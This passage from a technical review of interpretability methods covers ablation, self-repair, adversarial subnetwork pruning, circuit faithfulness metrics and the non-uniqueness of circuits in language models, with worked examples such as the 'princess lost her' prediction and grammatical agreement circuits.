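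The late MLP layers in the Chinchilla model fit this description well, because they lowered the preferred token's score before any ablation. Their compensation was also roughly proportional to the ablated layer's direct effect. Attention layer 20 is a less certain case. It may always contribute less when layer 18 contributes more, or it may respond only when layer 18 fails, and McGrath and colleagues did not test intermediate levels of ablation.

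In the naming task, Ahmad and colleagues could test ten of the GPT-2 Small heads from the published circuit. The seven that followed the law were all counterweights. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already explained two heads that lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. When the main heads are ablated, these two heads have less to suppress, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair in this task. The backup heads instead raise the score of a name they attend to, but attend to it less when the main heads already promote it. Both kinds of head can have a negative slope, so the law describes their behaviour but doesn't show that they share a mechanism.

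*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar difference in Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads one by one, suppression by other heads fell almost to zero, which the counterweight account predicts. Backup heads contributed more when the retrieval heads were fully ablated, but not when only the direct path from the retrieval heads to the backups was blocked. The backups must therefore also depend on changes in other components. This is compatible with the law, which covers indirect effects, but a direct connection to the missing signal cannot explain every case.

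### Does this happen with grammar?

The self-repair experiments used factual recall, true-or-false judgments, name identification and general text. No published study seems to have directly tested for self-repair or counterweights in subject-verb agreement or any other grammatical task.

Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit in Pythia-1b would be a good place to look for counterweights, because five of its neurons oppose the right verb. If these neurons offset head L13 H7, ablating the head also removes their opposition, so the measured effect understates how strongly the head promotes the right verb. Researchers could take the head's singular and plural outputs from minimal pairs, move its output from one to the other in steps, and check whether the five neurons' contributions change linearly.

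The closest linguistic evidence concerns redundancy rather than self-repair. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, trained a 125-million-parameter model in which some MLP units compute "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating it changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001. But the first layer's output also had a direction that separated the two kinds of words, and removing that whole direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. Many units carried the distinction, so losing one made little difference even if no other unit changed its behaviour.

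### Lesions of a microprocessor

Even an ablation with no spoofing and no compensation shows only that a behaviour depends on a component, which can reveal little about the component's function. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so the researchers could check their conclusions.

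Jonas and Kording (2017) damaged the roughly 3,500 transistors in a simulated MOS 6502 microprocessor one at a time, forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still start three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and damaging any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Another 200 were each necessary for two of the games, and 186 for just one.

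No transistor on the chip is specific to a game, even if removing it stops only Donkey Kong. Each transistor helps to carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if that operation goes wrong when the game needs it. Jonas and Kording therefore doubt that the same transistors would matter in the same way for other games. Even with a double dissociation, where removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the chip has no separate mechanism for either game.

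The test could also miss important parts. A game counted as working if the chip drew its first frame, so a transistor needed only later in the game would appear to have no function. The results may also depend on the replacement value. The researchers forced every damaged transistor on, and forcing them off might have stopped different games.

Millière and Buckner cite the study as a warning about ablation in neural networks, where the problem may be worse because one neuron often helps represent several unrelated things. A neuron whose removal impairs agreement might, like a transistor, perform a more general operation that agreement depends on. For example, the heads that help Pythia-1b with filler-gap dependencies also affect pronoun binding and quantifiers.

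Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the experimenter could control exactly which operation the chip was performing and knew which operations to look for. Minimal pairs come closer to this than whole video games do, but choosing the right verb still takes several steps, so a minimal pair does not isolate a single operation.

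## When a subnetwork works but is not what the model uses

Keeping a subnetwork and removing everything else can also mislead, because the subnetwork may give the right answers alone even though the full model reaches them in a different way or with many more components. Lepori and colleagues saw an early sign of this when they found subnetworks that performed grammatical checks in isolation even in untrained networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how large the difference can be in a trained model.

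### Splitting the weights into small pieces

Their model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. Since a single head or neuron may not correspond to a single function, the researchers wrote each of the 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers as a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each term is one piece. It measures how much of the direction V its input contains and writes that amount of the direction U to its output. Many different sums give the same matrix, so the researchers needed a criterion for choosing one. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, looks for pieces of which the model needs only a few at a time:

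1. A second network estimates how important each piece is at the current token, from 0 (unneeded) to 1 (needed).
2. The program multiplies each piece by a number between its importance and 1. A needed piece stays as it is, while an unneeded one may be absent, partly present or fully present.
3. The program chooses these numbers in two ways: at random, and by searching for the combination that changes the model's output most. The search is the adversarial part.
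4. Gradient descent adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates to keep the output close to the original model's in both cases, with a penalty on importance.

Adversarial masking is stricter than removing all the unneeded pieces at once. For example, if one piece adds 2 to a word's score and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an ordinary mask can discard them. But restoring only one of them shifts the score by 2, so both count as important under adversarial masking.

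The finished decomposition has about 10,000 active pieces. On average, the model needs 205 of them at each token.

### The princess and the prince

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the pieces behind this one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the decomposition and learned new importances in two ways. Ordinary pruning required only that the kept pieces predict "her" with the others removed, as in subnetwork probing. Adversarial pruning also required the prediction to survive when a search restored the other pieces in the most damaging combination. They did the same for "his" in "The prince lost his crown", where the full model's probability is 0.512. The table shows the probability of the right pronoun:

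| Pronoun and pruning method | Pieces kept | Others removed | Others restored at random | Others restored in the worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", ordinary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her", adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", adversarial | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six pieces look like a complete explanation by the usual standards, but the adversarial search found a way to restore other pieces that made "her" almost impossible. Four of the six carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". Random restoration did not expose their failure, and when the researchers pruned with it, they kept 14 pieces that failed the adversarial test just as badly.

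The larger sets are also incomplete, since the worst combination makes both pronouns less probable than in the full model. The two sets share 95 pieces. Ordinary pruning for "his" again kept six pieces, and the model predicted "his" with only these, even after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the masculine pronoun is a default, much as the singular verb was for the LSTMs.

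A test on brackets shows that ordinary masking can make a layer seem irrelevant even though the full model depends on it. After "< u , v", the full model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the pieces that write the output of layer 1's attention at that position cut this to 0.015. But when the researchers kept only the 158 pieces found by adversarial pruning and then removed the layer 1 pieces among them, the probability stayed at about 1.000 under ordinary masking. With adversarial restoration, the same removal cut it to 0.021. Some of the damage to the full model may have been general, however, because its most probable next token became the end-of-text marker.

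### Why outscoring the model is a warning sign

The full model gives "her" a lower probability than the six pieces do because it also runs computations that favour other words. Pruning removed those computations and whatever normally limits them, so the six pieces leave out part of how the full model arrives at its answer. The 150 pieces also reach 1.000 when everything else is removed, so they may also leave out part of that process.

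The pruning objective encourages this because it rewards a high probability for "her", rather than the full model's probability of 0.586. To match the full model, a subnetwork would have to keep some of the competing pieces.

Kumon and Yanaka's translation subnetworks are a grammatical example. They far outscored the full network on new sentence structures, so the full network's errors must come from something the masks removed. An account of how the full network translates therefore has to include it.

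### How much earlier research does this affect?

Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem is likely wherever researchers choose subnetworks by masking without an adversarial test, which they say includes a large fraction of the literature. When they announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, they said more cautiously that the result "casts some doubt" on most other methods. Learned masks for grammar are among these methods.

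These examples support the warning but do not justify a general conclusion about earlier work. The detailed cases come from a few short prompts in one small model. A mask fitted to a single prediction can exploit coincidences more easily than one that must work on hundreds of sentences, as most earlier masks had to. The contrast between 6 and 150 pieces also exaggerates the effect of the adversarial test, because the penalty on importance was about 11 times as strong in the ordinary pruning. In the bracket example, the penalty was only twice as strong, and the difference was still large, at 14 versus 158 pieces.

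The test may also be too strict. The search can combine pieces in proportions that never occur in the full model, where all of them are present. A collapse shows that the rest of the network could override the six pieces, but not that it normally does. The decomposition itself fails if the search runs long enough. Its divergence from the original model's predictions, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable, and they have no firm answer to how much is enough.

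A small set can still reveal a pathway the model uses. The six pieces are almost exactly the most influential ones in the 150-piece set. Removing just one of them, the piece that delivers information about gender, from the full model changed its top prediction from "her" to "his". This is direct evidence for the pathway, although the pathway is only part of the computation.

### Faithfulness scores depend on the test

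Even without an adversary, a circuit's score can change greatly with details of the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. It then retested the hand-built circuit for the naming task in GPT-2 Small, which had originally recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name.

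That figure came from mean ablation of whole components at specified word positions. Ablating individual connections, which fits the circuit's definition better, raised the typical score to well over 100%. Taking replacement values from other sentences and ablating at every position each lowered the score. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

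The circuit's score also depends on how researchers average the results. Suppose the full model's gaps between the right and wrong names are 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the average gaps gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5 = 100%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (75% + 200%) ÷ 2 = 137.5%. The second method also gave higher scores in the naming task. An average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions, and on some prompts the circuit's score was in the tens of thousands of percent.

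Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrated this on tiny transformers compiled from known instructions, so they knew the correct circuit. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every input. The connection belonged in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroyed this information, but not when values were swapped in from another input, which left it intact.

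Likewise, an agreement circuit tested with zero ablation may need to include the components that make the model expect a verb as well as those that carry the subject's number.

### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced a single faithfulness score with three tests of what an ideal circuit should do:

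- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. With the tolerance that the researchers chose, the circuit should win on 40–60% of inputs.
- **Independence:** Once the circuit is gone, the complement's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

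The equivalence test penalises a circuit for beating the model too often, which a simple accuracy threshold would not do. The researchers applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that others had found in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
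| Variable names in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Naming task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Years task | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Removing about half of the connections in the years circuit, or a fifth of those in the naming circuit, did not reduce its faithfulness much. Yet the circuits were not arbitrary, since both were more faithful than random subnetworks containing 90% of the model's connections.

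Shi and colleagues also found that damage from removal is a poor measure of a circuit's quality. Removing the naming or years circuit by swapping in activations from a contrasting input did more harm than swapping the whole model's activations. A mixture of normal and swapped activations can evidently disrupt a model more than swapping all of them.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

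If several subnetworks pass the same test, passing it cannot show which one the model uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to check exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly alone. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations, or ways to describe its neurons as logical operations such as AND and OR.

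Enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues note that having several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the network. It is a problem for anyone trying to locate a skill.

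Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives in GPT-2. They trained a mask over the connections for one task, then trained a second mask with a penalty for choosing the same connections. Both subnetworks had to work with everything else set to zero. The tasks included several from BLiMP:

| Task | First subnetwork | Second subnetwork | Intersection over union |
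|---|---|---|---|
| Naming task | 100% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Pronoun gender agreement | 96.0% | 95.3% | 6.2% |
| Pronoun number agreement | 98.0% | 91.3% | 5.3% |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 100% | 96.2% | 5.8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many separate mechanisms for one task, all active in normal operation, unlike the backups that take over in self-repair. But a subnetwork's success in isolation does not show that the intact model uses it, as the princess example makes clear.

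The subnetworks may also be less separate than the percentages suggest. The two for the naming task share 96 connections, about twice as many as two random sets of the same sizes would. The researchers made 20 subnetworks for this task, and 11 connections appeared in all of them, when essentially none would by chance. Those 11 alone were over 90% accurate, so the subnetworks seem to have a common core that the overlap score doesn't show.

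Chen and colleagues reduced this core to three connections that still gave the right name 86.7% of the time. They argue that these three are not essential either, because they found accurate subnetworks without them after splitting the task by the order of the names. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

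The three connections form a path through head 7 in layer 10, one of the two heads that, according to *Copy Suppression*, lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. Nothing in the three-connection subnetwork controls where this head attends, so it probably attends to every word equally and lowers a name's score once for each appearance. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the wrong name appears twice and the right name once. That difference alone would favour "Mary", although in the full model the head tends to lower the right name's score. If this explanation is correct, the subnetwork gets the right answer through a shortcut instead of the model's own method.

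### Different connections, same mechanism

Circuits that differ in structure can still compute an answer the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens differed in their connections, but the circuits for rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

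A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement found the same pattern in all five models. Repeating the search on similar tokens also produced different circuits, so some of the variation comes from the search. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two.

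The researchers could see the shared connections only when they tested exactly the connections in each circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which restores much of the model. Keeping these extra connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and made incomplete circuits look faithful.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models and found that the results depended on the size of the components. Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs were consistent, but removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent. A consistent circuit may therefore consist largely of components that the model needs for many tasks.

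The number of alternatives may also depend on the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports testing every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data change slightly. They studied GPT-2 Small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters, using the same gradient method that Hanna and colleagues used to compare formal and functional tasks. For each task, they drew 100 new samples from the same set of sentences and searched for a circuit in each sample. The circuits had an average intersection over union of 0.56. Part of the low overlap that other studies found between different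 tasks may therefore come from unstable circuits. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. They also caution that instability does not prove that there are several valid circuits, because some of it may come from small samples or errors in the gradient estimates.

Of their three tasks, agreement was the least sensitive to the search settings. In one Llama model, the agreement circuits from all settings overlapped with a typical one by at least 0.53, while the overlap fell below 0.1 for names and years. But these agreement circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour. They had only 16 to 25 connections, and their predictions differed from the full model's on 73–76% of the sentences.
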